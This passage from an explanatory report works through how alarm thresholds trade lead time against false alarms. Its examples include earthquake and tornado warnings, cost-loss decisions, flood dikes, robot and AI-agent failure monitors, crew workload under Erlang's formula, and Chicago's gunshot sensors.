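| 10% | 8.2% of *g* | 73% | 70% |
| 5% | 6.4% of *g* | about 84% | 79% |

A user who sets the alert at the level of shaking that causes damage misses 72% of damaging earthquakes. Most damaging shaking comes from smaller earthquakes that happen to shake a site harder than expected. Each smaller earthquake is unlikely to do this, but there are so many of them that the ones that do outnumber the large earthquakes predicted to cause damage. Simulations of 480,000 years of earthquakes around San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield showed the same pattern.

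As the alert threshold falls, each extra earthquake caught brings more false alerts. For every 100 damaging earthquakes, lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% catches 45 more and adds about 158 false alerts, or 3.5 for each extra earthquake caught. Lowering it from 10% to 5% catches about 11 more and adds about 146 false alerts, or 13 for each. The share of alerts that are false rises only from 70% to 79% in this second step, which greatly understates how many false alerts it adds for each extra earthquake caught.

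Thirteen false alerts may be acceptable to an office worker who only has to shelter under a desk for a few seconds. But each dispatch occupies a crew for six hours, so the two-crew service would spend 78 crew-hours on 13 false alarms to reach one more event. That is more than a day and a half of both crews' time. Minson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about users whose response is expensive. They doubt that these alerts would help a nuclear power plant, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

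Together, the two studies show that lowering the threshold gives users longer warnings and fewer missed earthquakes, but more false alerts. Each study leaves out the other's main difficulty, since the 2018 calculations ignore the variation in shaking and the 2019 simulations assume that every alert arrives in time. A real system faces both difficulties, so it should do worse than either study suggests.

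### Tornado warnings since 2011

In the mid-2000s the US National Weather Service missed its false-alarm target for tornado warnings. It explained that, with its methods at the time, detecting more tornadoes meant accepting a higher false-alarm ratio. According to its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006), its warnings in the 2005 fiscal year detected 75% of tornadoes and gave an average lead time of 13 minutes, but 77% of the warnings were false alarms.

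Forecasters later seem to have moved in the other direction. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, compared the warnings with the agency's current goals:

| Measure | Goal | Record since fiscal year 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | At least 72% | Consistently missed |
| Average lead time | At least 13 minutes | Consistently missed |
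| False-alarm ratio | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

After the tornadoes of spring 2011, which included the one that hit Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave less lead time, while its false-alarm ratio fell slightly. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, which covers 1986 to 2016, for the explanation that forecasters became less willing to issue warnings because they wanted fewer false alarms. If so, the agency gave up a good deal of detection and lead time for a small improvement in false alarms.

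Recent lead times are well short of 13 minutes. Bewley and colleagues report that, since 2017, the agency's official measure has been 0.85 minutes, or 12%, higher than the time from warning to touchdown, which implies an official lead of about 8 minutes and a lead before touchdown of about 7. The official measure is higher because it averages the lead over every minute the tornado is on the ground. In December 2022, forecasters near Dallas issued a warning 7 minutes after a tornado touched down, and the official lead was still 2.65 minutes.

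The fall from 13 minutes to about 7 overstates the decline. Before October 2007, forecasters warned whole counties. Since then, they have warned a smaller area along the storm's likely path. A tornado is more likely to miss the smaller area, but the warning disturbs fewer people who are in no danger.

Warnings for roughly the strongest 3% of tornadoes have met the 13-minute goal since 2008, possibly because their storms are easier to recognise on radar, which in the formula means more information per observation. But part of the difference may come from how lead time is measured, since each extra minute a tornado spends on the ground adds 30 seconds to its official lead time if forecasters issued a warning before touchdown.

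The National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026), in *From Vision to Value*. If 71% were false, the most that the goal allows, that would be about 2,140 false alarms. This figure doesn't account for any effect on people's willingness to take shelter next time.

### When confidence comes too late

Before an aid agency designs a response, it can check whether the action has the window that Thompson and Gibbins describe. If the action needs more lead time than remains when the forecast reaches the confidence the agency demands, there is no window, and they call the shortfall an anticipation gap.

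Suppose an agency needs five days to deliver water-purification tablets and will act only when the chance of a flood reaches 75%. If forecasts for the river reach 75% only three days ahead, the gap is two days. Thompson and Gibbins give three ways to close it.

The agency could act faster by storing the tablets near the river, writing its plans in advance and releasing the money automatically based on the forecast, without a committee meeting first. If that isn't enough, it may have to drop the slower parts of the plan and keep only what it can finish in three days.

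The agency can also act on a less confident forecast. If the forecast reaches 50% five days ahead, a 50% threshold gives the agency the lead time it needs, but up to half of its actions will then be in vain, assuming that the probabilities are reliable. Thompson and Gibbins suggest using low-confidence forecasts for cheap actions that nobody will regret, such as teaching people about flood risk. More expensive work would then wait for a better forecast.

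The third way is to improve the forecast until it reaches 75% five days ahead. An aid agency can't usually do this itself, but it can tell forecasters which river, season and lead time matter most to it.

Thompson and Gibbins credit the first method, faster activation, with recently making it possible to act before tropical cyclones, which often leave only two or three days to do so. Their mainly conceptual account draws on a survey of 28 practitioners and six interviews, which they don't treat as representative, and it doesn't measure how often gaps occur. They also point out that an agency can't do the calculation without knowing how accuracy falls as lead time increases for its own hazard and location. Researchers have measured this for extreme heat, but for few other hazards.

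### Getting more warning without more false alarms

Changing the alarm threshold only trades missed events against false alarms. To catch more events at the same false-alarm rate, a service needs to get more information from its readings or accept a shorter minimum lead time.

According to the formula, better data reduces the delay needed to make false alarms rarer. A second, equally good sensor with independent errors doubles the information in each round of readings, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 rounds of delay instead of 4.6. For the pump, halving the noise quadruples the information and reduces the added delay to about 1.2 readings. A second sensor that shares the first one's errors helps much less. In the Korean road-ice forecasts, using humidity and recent conditions cut false alarms by about three-quarters with little loss of lead time.

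For tornadoes, the most promising source of better data is the Warn-on-Forecast System, which predicts how individual storms will develop so that forecasters don't have to wait for signs of a tornado on radar. *2025 In a Flash* (2025), a report by the National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes how forecasters used the system in March 2025 to alert first responders in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before a strong tornado. That is many times the usual lead time, but it is one success, and the laboratory that reported it helped develop the system. To tell whether forecasters can warn this early without raising more false alarms, we would also need to know how many two-hour alerts were not followed by a tornado.

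Minson and colleagues expect that new methods, which use the shaking already recorded to predict shaking elsewhere, could reduce the variation in earthquake predictions by about 20%, which would mean fewer false and missed alerts. But if large and small earthquakes start alike, no number of sensors can show in the first few seconds that a rupture will reach San Francisco, because that information doesn't exist yet.

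A faster response helps in either case. If the two-crew service moved its base and cut the outward journey from an hour to 30 minutes, the required lead would fall from 2 hours to 1 hour 30 minutes. The managers could use the extra half-hour to reach more events in time or to wait for more evidence before raising each alarm. With a reading every 20 minutes, waiting half an hour adds 1.5 readings. At 0.5 units each, these would cut false alarms by a factor of about 2.1, from the Early setting's 12 a day to about 6, and each crew would still arrive as long before the event as it does now.

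## Weighing the cost of a false alarm against the cost of acting late

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much disruption a response causes and how much harm it prevents when the event comes. Given the same forecast, an office worker deciding whether to shelter under a desk and an operator deciding whether to shut down a nuclear plant can sensibly act at very different probabilities.

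### The cost-loss rule

Suppose an action costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss of L if it does. If the probability of the event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, and acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C ÷ L

This is the *cost-loss rule*, and C ÷ L is the *cost-loss ratio*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre ECMWF, traces the idea to the early twentieth century and lists ratios from studies of real decisions, including 0.125 for gritting winter roads and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners. A road authority with a ratio of 0.125 should send the gritters whenever the chance of ice is above 12.5%. On nights when the chance is only just above that, about seven trips in eight will be unnecessary, but the authority will still save slightly more than it spends.

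The rule can also be used to check an existing threshold. An aid agency that acts only when the chance of a flood reaches 75% is behaving as if the action cost three-quarters of the harm it prevents. If the action is distributing water-purification tablets, and this costs much less than that, the agency's threshold is too high.

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts were less accurate than never predicting a tornado, but they look better by this rule. Suppose that preparing a region costs C and prevents a loss of L if a tornado strikes. Over his 2,803 forecasts, following Finley would have cost 100C for the preparations plus 23L for the tornadoes he missed. Never preparing would have cost 51L, and always preparing 2,803C. With a cost-loss ratio (C/L) of 0.05 and L set to 1, the totals are 28 for following Finley, 51 for never preparing and about 140 for always preparing.

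Following his forecasts is the cheapest of the three policies when the ratio is between about 0.009 and 0.28. The upper limit is the share of his tornado forecasts that were right. The lower limit is the chance of a tornado when he forecast none, and preparing every time is cheapest for anyone whose ratio is below it.

Forecasters often express this saving as *relative economic value*, which is the saving over the better of "always act" and "never act", divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. At a ratio of 0.05, Finley's forecasts score 47%. *GenCast* (2023) uses this measure for an AI weather model, and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses it for forecasts of extreme rain two to six hours ahead. The score depends on the user's ratio. In one of Richardson's examples, a five-day rain forecast had about 40% of the value of a perfect one for users with a ratio near 0.3, and no value for users below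 0.2 or above 0.6.

The rule requires reliable forecast probabilities, meaning that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. It also assumes that money can measure all the consequences and that the user cares only about the average cost over the long run. If a single missed flood could bankrupt a town, the town has good reason to act at a lower probability.

### When a late action does less

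So far the action has prevented the whole loss, however late it starts. In practice a crew that arrives late usually prevents less. Let e be the *effectiveness* of the action, the share of the loss that it can still prevent at a given lead time. The test becomes

p × e × L > C

and the probability needed is C ÷ (e × L). For an action that costs 10 against a loss of 100:

| Share of the loss that acting can still prevent | Probability needed |
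|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

The threshold should therefore rise as the event gets closer, if the cost of acting stays the same. A 20% chance justifies acting while there is time to prevent most of the damage, but not when a late response will barely help. Once the action can prevent no more than 10% of the loss, it isn't worth taking even if the event is certain.

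*A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) applies a version of this test to de-icing crews. In its example, sending a ground crew costs $50,000 and the avoidable loss is $400,000. The crew should go at a 12.5% chance of icing if it can prevent all of that loss, and at 25% if it can prevent half. The method sets a higher threshold for starting a response than for ending it, so that dispatchers don't keep sending crews out and calling them back as the forecast changes. The method can allow for travel, but the example sets the mobilisation time to zero, which removes much of the difficulty.

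### Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

The test compares acting with doing nothing. A manager who has time to spare can also wait for a better forecast, which may prevent a wasted trip but make the response less effective.

Suppose the loss is 100 and the probability of the event is now 0.3. Acting now would prevent 80% of the loss, while acting tomorrow would prevent only 40%. Tomorrow's forecast has a 36% chance of raising the probability to 0.75. Otherwise, the probability will fall to about 0.05.

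If the manager acts now, the average cost is C for the action plus 0.3 × 20 = 6 for the damage that still occurs. If the manager waits and acts only on the higher forecast, the action costs 0.36C on average. Damage after a high forecast adds 16.2 to the average (0.36 × 0.75 × 60) and damage after a low forecast adds 3, for a total of 0.36C + 19.2. Doing nothing costs 30 on average.

| Cost of the action | Act now | Wait | Never act | Cheapest |
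|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.0 | 22.8 | 30 | Act now |
| 22 | 28.0 | 27.1 | 30 | Wait |
| 27 | 33.0 | 28.9 | 30 | Wait |
| 35 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 30 | Never act |

Acting now is best if the action costs less than about 20.6. If it costs between that and 30, waiting is better. At 30 or more, the action isn't worth taking even on the higher forecast.

The simple test gets part of this range wrong. It supports acting now at any cost up to 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24, because that beats doing nothing, but between 20.6 and 24 waiting has a lower expected cost. Between 24 and 30, the test rules out acting now, but a manager who treated that as final would miss the chance to act profitably tomorrow.

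A faster crew makes waiting more attractive. If acting tomorrow could still prevent 60% of the loss instead of 40%, the break-even cost would fall from 20.6 to about 12.2. But waiting is worthwhile only when the next forecast might change the decision. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to be 0.3 again, waiting would only make the response less effective.

To use this method, a manager has to know how likely each possible later forecast is, and forecasters rarely publish those probabilities. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2021) tested a decision rule of this kind on real temperature forecasts. In most settings, the rule led to better decisions than three simpler schemes.

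American power companies face a similar choice when they borrow repair crews from one another before a storm. The daily rates don't depend on when a company asks, but if it asks late, others may already have taken the crews. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, measured how much accuracy a company gains by waiting. They used AI weather forecasts to predict which counties would lose power, and imagined placing crews in the 10% of counties most at risk. Then they checked what share of outages, weighted by severity, fell in those counties during the worst tenth of six-hour periods in 2024.

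| When the company commits | Crews it gets | Share of outages in counties with crews |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours ahead | All | 35.6% |
| 24 hours ahead | 80% | 30.8% |
| 24 hours ahead | 60% | 25.8% |
| 72 hours ahead | All | 31.6% |
| 120 hours ahead | All | 23.8% |

Committing three days ahead, when every crew is available, is better than committing one day ahead, unless the company can still get about 83% of its crews at the last minute. Five days ahead is clearly too early, because accuracy falls about twice as much between three days and five as it does between one and three.

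The 83% figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 63% to 100%. It may also make waiting look worse than it is, because some of the outages it counts had already begun when the company would have committed its crews. When Golkar and colleagues counted only counties within 24 hours of the start of their outage, the three-day forecast fell further behind the one-day forecast, at 43.1% against 50.6%. They also assumed that a company short of crews would leave out the counties least at risk, which favours waiting, though few companies may be able to choose so precisely.

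### How long it takes to build a dike

The worked example assumed that effectiveness fell from 80% to 40%. *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) instead calculates effectiveness from the speed of the work. In its hypothetical scenario, workers protect an area by building a square ring of sandbags around it. The flood forecasts are real, issued up to 14 days ahead for a stretch of the Nile at Akokoro, Uganda, from 2008 to 2015.

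A false alarm costs the price of the dike, a miss costs the full flood damage, and a hit costs the price of the dike plus the damage to whatever lies outside it. Workers lay a fixed number of bags a day, so an earlier alarm lets them build a longer dike. The dike forms a square ring, so one half as long encloses only a quarter of the area, and losing a few days of work can greatly reduce the area protected.

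| Flood size | Lead needed to protect the whole area | Best lead time for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Small | About 4 days | 4 to 5 days |
| Medium | About 7 days | 7 days |
| Big | Out of reach, since the budget covers 30% of the area | 10 days, with little benefit |

For small and medium floods, the best time to act was about the last moment when the workers could still finish the ring. Acting earlier meant relying on a worse forecast without adding protection. When Bischiniotis and colleagues assumed that workers could lay any number of bags in a day, the best lead time fell to one day, the lead time with the most accurate forecast.

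For big floods, however, the system lost money at many lead times because the budget paid for too small a ring to justify its cost. With an unlimited budget but the usual working speed, the benefit kept growing as lead time increased to 14 days, even though forecasts that early caught only four of the 12 floods. When the possible damage is very large and the work is slow, acting on a poor early forecast can be worth more than waiting for a better one.

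The team also tested a two-stage response. If the 14-day forecast showed a flood, volunteers received inexpensive training so they could later lay sandbags faster and more cheaply. Workers built the dike only if a later forecast also showed a flood. For medium floods, this moved the best time to build from seven days ahead to six, because the faster work left an extra day to wait for a better forecast.

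The second stage probably helps less than it appears to, because Bischiniotis and colleagues compared the best of nine threshold combinations for the two-stage system with a one-stage system at a single threshold of 90%. For small and medium floods at short lead times, though, even the worst combination often did better than the one-stage system.

These lead times are illustrations, not advice for Akokoro. To get enough cases, the team counted any flow in the top 20% as a small flood and any in the top 10% as a big one, and treated the forecasting model's own starting values as the true flows. Even so, there were only 12 to 21 floods of each size. The team also assumed that acting in vain costs nothing beyond the dike itself.

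### When costs change during a case

*Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) presents a more general framework for offices that handle long-running cases. One example is UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefit. Some people keep receiving benefit after they find work, and UWV rarely gets the money back. An investigation in the second month can stop most of the overpayment, but one in the tenth can stop only what remains.

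The framework has the three quantities used so far, which are the cost of acting, the loss and the effectiveness. Each can change as the case goes on. It adds a fourth, the *cost of compensation*, for harm done by an unnecessary intervention. A bank that wrongly blocks a customer's card, for example, pays for a new card and may also lose the customer. Writing K for this cost, acting is worthwhile when

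p > (C + K) ÷ (e × L + K)

If acting costs 10 and prevents 80% of a loss of 100, it is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%. If a false alarm also adds a compensation cost of 20, the threshold rises to (10 + 20) ÷ (80 + 20), or 30%. The annoyance or harm that false alarms cause can matter more than the expense of the response.

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tried many thresholds on past cases and kept the one with the lowest total cost, rather than calculating it from a formula like this one. Their method doesn't depend on the model's probabilities being reliable. They tested it on records of Dutch loan applications, Italian traffic fines and UWV's benefit cases, with a range of invented costs. Prediction was useful only when the loss was larger than the cost of acting, but not far larger. When the loss was no larger than that cost, it was best never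 to raise an alarm, and when it was far larger, it was best to raise one for every case.

They then let the system hold back an alarm until the probability had stayed above the threshold for up to seven consecutive steps in the case, much like the two-check rule for Korean road ice. Each step of delay can make the response less effective. The delay cut total costs by 20% or more in some settings, but in most the best choice was no delay, so the results were the same as before.

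Using one threshold early in a case and another later also helped in most settings, but with traffic fines it sometimes did worse than a single threshold. The cheapest policy there was never to raise an alarm, and the single threshold was high enough to do that. The two thresholds were fitted to patterns in past cases that didn't hold in new ones. Setting extra thresholds requires enough past cases to avoid this.

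### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Managers can also calculate how many false alarms a system can raise before it does more harm than good. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) did this in *RESCUE* for software that watches a robot arm and raises an alarm when a task seems to be going wrong. The response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again.

In their simulations, a failing robot keeps trying until it runs out of time at 220 steps, and then needs a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the rest of the wasted run. A false alarm costs an unnecessary reset and throws away a run that would have succeeded. If p is the share of runs that fail, the break-even point is

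affordable false-alarm rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (share of failures caught × time saved on each) ÷ cost of one false alarm

The false-alarm rate here is the share of successful runs that the monitor interrupts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured all losses in resets, and assumed that the time a typical successful run takes is worth a tenth of a reset.

One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has stopped making progress. With the first of two robot-control models, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor caught 88% of them. It typically did so at step 133, which saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets. That is one for the reset itself and 0.30 for completing the task from a fresh start, less 0.06 for the time that the interrupted run would still have taken. The formula then gives

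0.159 × (0.88 × 0.09) ÷ 1.24 ≈ 1%

One false alarm wastes about as much as 14 correct ones save. The monitor's threshold was set to interrupt 5% of successful runs, but it interrupted 7.25% of new successful runs. In 1,000 runs, it would save about 11 resets by stopping failures early and waste about 78 on false alarms.

| | First robot model | Second robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable rate for an ideal detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
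| Affordable rate for the real monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual rate of the real monitor | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even an ideal detector, which recognises every failure at the first step, is worth using only if it interrupts no more than about one successful run in 30, because most runs succeed and stopping a failure early saves little.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, 61 of the 75 verdicts from five standard accuracy and timing scores were favorable. But when judged by cost, none of the 15 was reliably better than leaving the robot alone.

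When an alarm triggered a gentler response, in which the robot paused, let go and backed away before trying again, the extra cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, but not far enough to show a clear benefit on the two main tests. Frequent failures also helped, and one monitor saved money in a test where 34% of runs failed.

The formula is only as reliable as the costs that go into it, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed theirs. For the progress monitor with the first robot model, the conclusion held when they halved the value of time or multiplied it by five. A bigger limitation is that every failure in the simulations was a robot running out of time. A real arm can break something or hurt someone, and an alarm that prevents that is worth far more than one that saves a few seconds.

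### When the response can spoil a success

An interrupted robot loses time but can start again, whereas some unnecessary responses do lasting harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Intervention Paradox* using AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. A second model, the critic, monitored each agent and predicted whether it would fail. When the critic raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last step or warned the agent that it was likely to fail.

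Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that intervention spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when

p > d ÷ (r + d)

This is the earlier formula that includes the cost of compensation, applied to a response that has no cost of its own, rescues a fraction r of bad runs and spoils a fraction d of good ones. If intervening is as likely to spoil a good run as to rescue a bad one, it helps only when the agent fails more than half the time.

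In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, one agent failed about 89% of the time. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures but spoiled about 56% of the successes, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time (0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56)). The agent's failure rate was above that threshold, and in the full test of 202 tasks, intervention raised the success rate slightly, by 2.8 percentage points.

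On easier tasks, intervention mostly did harm. The critic scored 0.94 at ranking failing runs above successful ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet on a set of questions that one agent answered correctly 64% of the time, the best version of the system cut that agent's success rate by about 26 points. The same version did not lower another agent's success rate on those questions, mainly because the two agents reacted differently to correction.

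Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail would raise success on those questions by just 4 to 8 points. They traced nearly all the harm to interventions in an agent's first two steps, when there was the least evidence of trouble and the agent was often already about to give the right answer.

The threshold d ÷ (r + d) applies to the whole system, not to a single alarm. Both r and d depend on how often the critic raises an alarm, so they shift when its alarm threshold changes. For one agent, Vasudev and colleagues tried six alarm thresholds, and all six did worse than no intervention. The formula also gives every task equal weight and leaves out the time that intervention takes.

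They recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without intervention before switching a system on. This takes little work, but if an agent succeeds at only one task in ten, a pilot of 50 contains about five successes, and d is estimated from only those five. Repeating the runs improves the estimate only to a limited extent. The pilot also has to use the same kind of task as the real work, because both rates varied widely between agents and tasks.

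### The price of a responder who is already busy

None of these rules for judging alarms accounts for alarms that come when every responder is busy. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that a UWV employee who investigates one case can't investigate another, and suggest adding an average overpayment to the cost of each investigation as a rough allowance. But their system still assumes that every alarm gets a response, whatever the workload. The rules also leave out lost trust. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* accounts for it by adding a penalty when false alarms repeat.

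The two-crew service shows how misleading the omission can be. Suppose every dispatch costs the same, and every event that a crew reaches in time saves the same amount of harm. The managers can then judge each step to a more sensitive setting by its extra dispatches and the extra events with at least two hours' warning:

| Step | Extra dispatches per day | Extra events with enough warning | Worth it if a dispatch costs less than |
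|---|---|---|---|
| No service to Late | 3.4 | 1.2 | 35% of the harm a timely visit prevents |
| Late to Middle | 3.6 | 1.2 | 33% |
| Middle to Early | 8.6 | 1.0 | 12% |

If the burden of a dispatch is 10% of the harm a timely visit prevents, every step passes and the managers should choose the Early setting. But answering its 15.6 alarms a day would take about 94 crew-hours, and two crews have only 48.

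## How travel, cooldown and false alarms use up crews

The two crews can answer only about half of the Early setting's alarms. The Late setting needs only about 20 of their 48 crew-hours a day, but some alarms will still come while both crews are out. The number of alarms the service loses this way depends on how often alarms come and how long each dispatch takes.

### From alarms to workload

The *workload* is the average number of crews that would be busy at once if another crew were always free:

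workload = alarms per day × busy time in days

A dispatch takes six hours, or a quarter of a day. The Early setting raises 15.6 alarms a day, so its workload is 15.6 × 0.25 = 3.9 crews.

| Setting | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | All alarms per day | Crews wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.6 | 12 | 15.6 | 3.9 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 4 | 7.0 | 1.75 |
| Late | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.85 |

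False alarms account for 3 of the 3.9 crews needed at the Early setting, but only a quarter of a crew at the Late setting.

The workload calculation has to include all six hours that a crew is busy. The crew works on site for only two of them, and a manager who counted just those two would put the Middle setting's workload at 0.58 crews and wrongly conclude that one crew was enough.

Even when the workload is smaller than the number of crews, a crew won't always be free. The Middle setting needs 1.75 crews on average and has two, but three alarms may come within an hour and then none for the rest of the day. The service can't save idle crew hours for busier times.

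### The share of alarms that find every crew busy

In 1917 the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang published a formula for the same problem in telephone exchanges, where a caller who finds every line in use has to give up. Writing a for the workload, *Erlang's loss formula* for two crews is

share of alarms lost = (a² ÷ 2) ÷ (1 + a + a² ÷ 2)

The formula comes from comparing how often crews go out with how often they come back. The Middle setting has seven alarms a day. A crew is out for a quarter of a day on average, so when one crew is out, the return rate is four a day. Over a long period, the service goes from no crews out to one as often as it goes from one to none, so it spends 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75 times as long with one crew out as with none.

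When both crews are out, returns come twice as fast, at eight a day. By the same reasoning, the service spends 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875 times as long with both crews out as with one. So for every hour with no crews out, there are 1.75 hours with one out and 0.875 × 1.75 ≈ 1.53 hours with both out. Both crews are out for 1.53 of every 4.28 hours, or 36% of the time. Since alarms come at random, 36% of them come when both crews are out, and the service loses them.

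With c crews, the top of the fraction is aᶜ ÷ c!, where c! means 1 × 2 × … × c. The bottom is the sum of the same expression for every number of crews from zero to c.

The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random at a steady average rate, that one alarm doesn't make another more likely, and that alarms don't wait for a crew to become free. The two-crew example also assumes that true and false alarms look alike to the dispatcher, so the service loses the same share of each. The formula uses only the average busy time, so it gives the same answer whether every dispatch takes six hours or half take three and half take nine.

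### What two crews can prevent

Suppose a crew prevents an event whenever it sets out at least two hours before it, and achieves nothing if it sets out later. The number of events prevented is then the number with enough warning multiplied by the share of alarms for which a crew is free. At the Early setting, that is 3.42 × 39%, or 1.34 a day.

| Setting | Alarms lost | Events per day with enough warning | Events prevented per day |
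|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 61% | 3.42 | 1.34 |
| Middle | 36% | 2.40 | 1.54 |
| Late | 16% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

With unlimited crews, the service would prevent every event it had enough warning of, and the Early setting would be best by a wide margin. With two crews, the Middle setting is best.

False alarms cause most of the Early setting's losses. Without them, it would lose only 18% of its alarms and prevent about 2.8 events a day. Instead, the crews go out about six times a day, and nearly five of those trips are for false alarms. They are busy 76% of the time, compared with 56% at the Middle setting, but prevent fewer events.

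By the same calculation, adding one false alarm a day to the Middle setting would raise the workload from 1.75 to 2 crews and the share of alarms lost from 36% to 40%. The service would then prevent 1.44 events a day instead of 1.54, or about one fewer event for every ten extra false alarms. The extra false alarms would also add fuel and wage costs.

Which setting is best depends on the number of crews. The table gives the events prevented per day:

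| Crews | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.99 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 2.23 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 3.42 | 2.40 | 1.20 |

The Early setting overtakes the Middle one only when the service has four crews. Hiring a third crew would prevent 0.44 more events a day at the Middle setting but only 0.14 more at the Late setting, where the first two crews are idle most of the time.

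### What the cooldown costs

Each dispatch includes two hours of cooldown. Without it, the busy time would be four hours and every workload would fall by a third.

| Setting | Crews wanted | Alarms lost | Events prevented per day | Gain from removing the cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.60 | 48% | 1.76 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 1.17 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.28 |
| Late | 0.57 | 9% | 1.09 | 0.08 |

The Middle setting is still best, but the Early setting is now close behind. Longer busy times hurt the settings with the most alarms, so a service with a long cooldown has more reason to be selective.

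At the Middle setting, removing the two-hour cooldown cuts the workload as much as removing 2.3 of the four daily false alarms would, and gives the service about 60% of the benefit of a third crew. But the calculation assumes the cooldown serves no purpose. If a crew needs that time to rest or restock, sending it out sooner could make the next visit less effective, which would offset some of the gain. Having someone else clean and restock the equipment would be safer than cutting the crew's rest.

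### Clusters, queues and distance

Real events often come in clusters. A storm can cause many in one night, and it will probably bring more false alarms too. Suppose stormy and calm weeks alternate, and all the alarms and events come in the stormy weeks, at twice the usual rate. The Middle setting would then lose 58% of its alarms instead of 36%. Averaged over both kinds of week, it would prevent 1.02 events a day, compared with 0.78 for the Late setting and 0.77 for the Early one. Every setting does worse with clustering, but the Early setting worsens most, dropping from second place to last.

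If alarms could wait for a free crew, the waiting list at the Early setting would keep growing until dispatchers started to discard old alarms, because alarms come in almost twice as fast as two crews can answer them. At the Middle setting, the crews could keep up in the long run, but the standard approximation for waiting lines gives an average wait of about 10 hours, and many of the events would have started by then. At the Late setting, the average wait would be about 40 minutes, which is still a problem because only half of that setting's hits have at least two hours' lead.

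A list that dropped each alarm once it was too old to be useful would work better. If an alarm came five hours before an event, it could wait up to three hours for a crew to return. Crews could then prevent some events that they now can't, but this wouldn't help the Early setting much. Two crews can make at most eight trips a day, and only 22% of that setting's alarms are both true and early enough. Unless dispatchers can tell which alarms those are, the Early setting can't prevent more than 1.75 events a day, however well they run the list. For the Middle setting, the limit is 2.4.

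An extra hour of travel each way adds two hours to the busy time and one hour to the required lead. If sites were two hours away instead of one, the longer busy time alone would cut the Middle setting's result from 1.54 to 1.32 events a day, and the Early setting's from 1.34 to 1.08. The service would also lose the events whose alarms came less than three hours ahead. A heavy workload can also increase travel distance, since a dispatcher whose nearest crew is out has to send one from further away. That keeps the second crew busy for longer, so it is more likely that no crew will be free for the next alarm.

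### Gunshot sensors in Chicago

The best real-world evidence of this effect comes from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire using microphones on buildings and streetlights. Software picks out likely shots, a human reviewer checks the recording, and a police dispatcher sends officers to the spot. ShotSpotter detects shots only after they are fired, so it gives no lead time, but its alerts take up officers just as forecast-driven alarms do.

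Chicago installed the sensors in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used this gradual rollout to measure the effect on emergency calls unrelated to gunfire. They compared the change in response times after a district got sensors with the change over the same period in districts without them. Dispatchers took 22% longer to send officers, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

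A 2024 draft of the study covers the most urgent calls from 2016 to 2022. Before the sensors, sending an officer took about 5 minutes on average and arrival took about 13. The sensors added about one minute to the first and nearly two to the second. The fall in arrests is small in absolute terms, because only about 3% of these calls led to an arrest in the first place.

Topper and Ferrazares estimate that the city's roughly 70 alerts a day took up about 75 officer-hours. On average, each alert occupied just over three officers for about 20 minutes after they arrived. The estimate excludes travel, so the total time must have been longer. Dispatchers gave the alerts the same priority as the most urgent emergency calls and sent the same officers to both. Unlike alarms in the two-crew service, emergency calls wait until an officer is free, so the extra workload caused delays.

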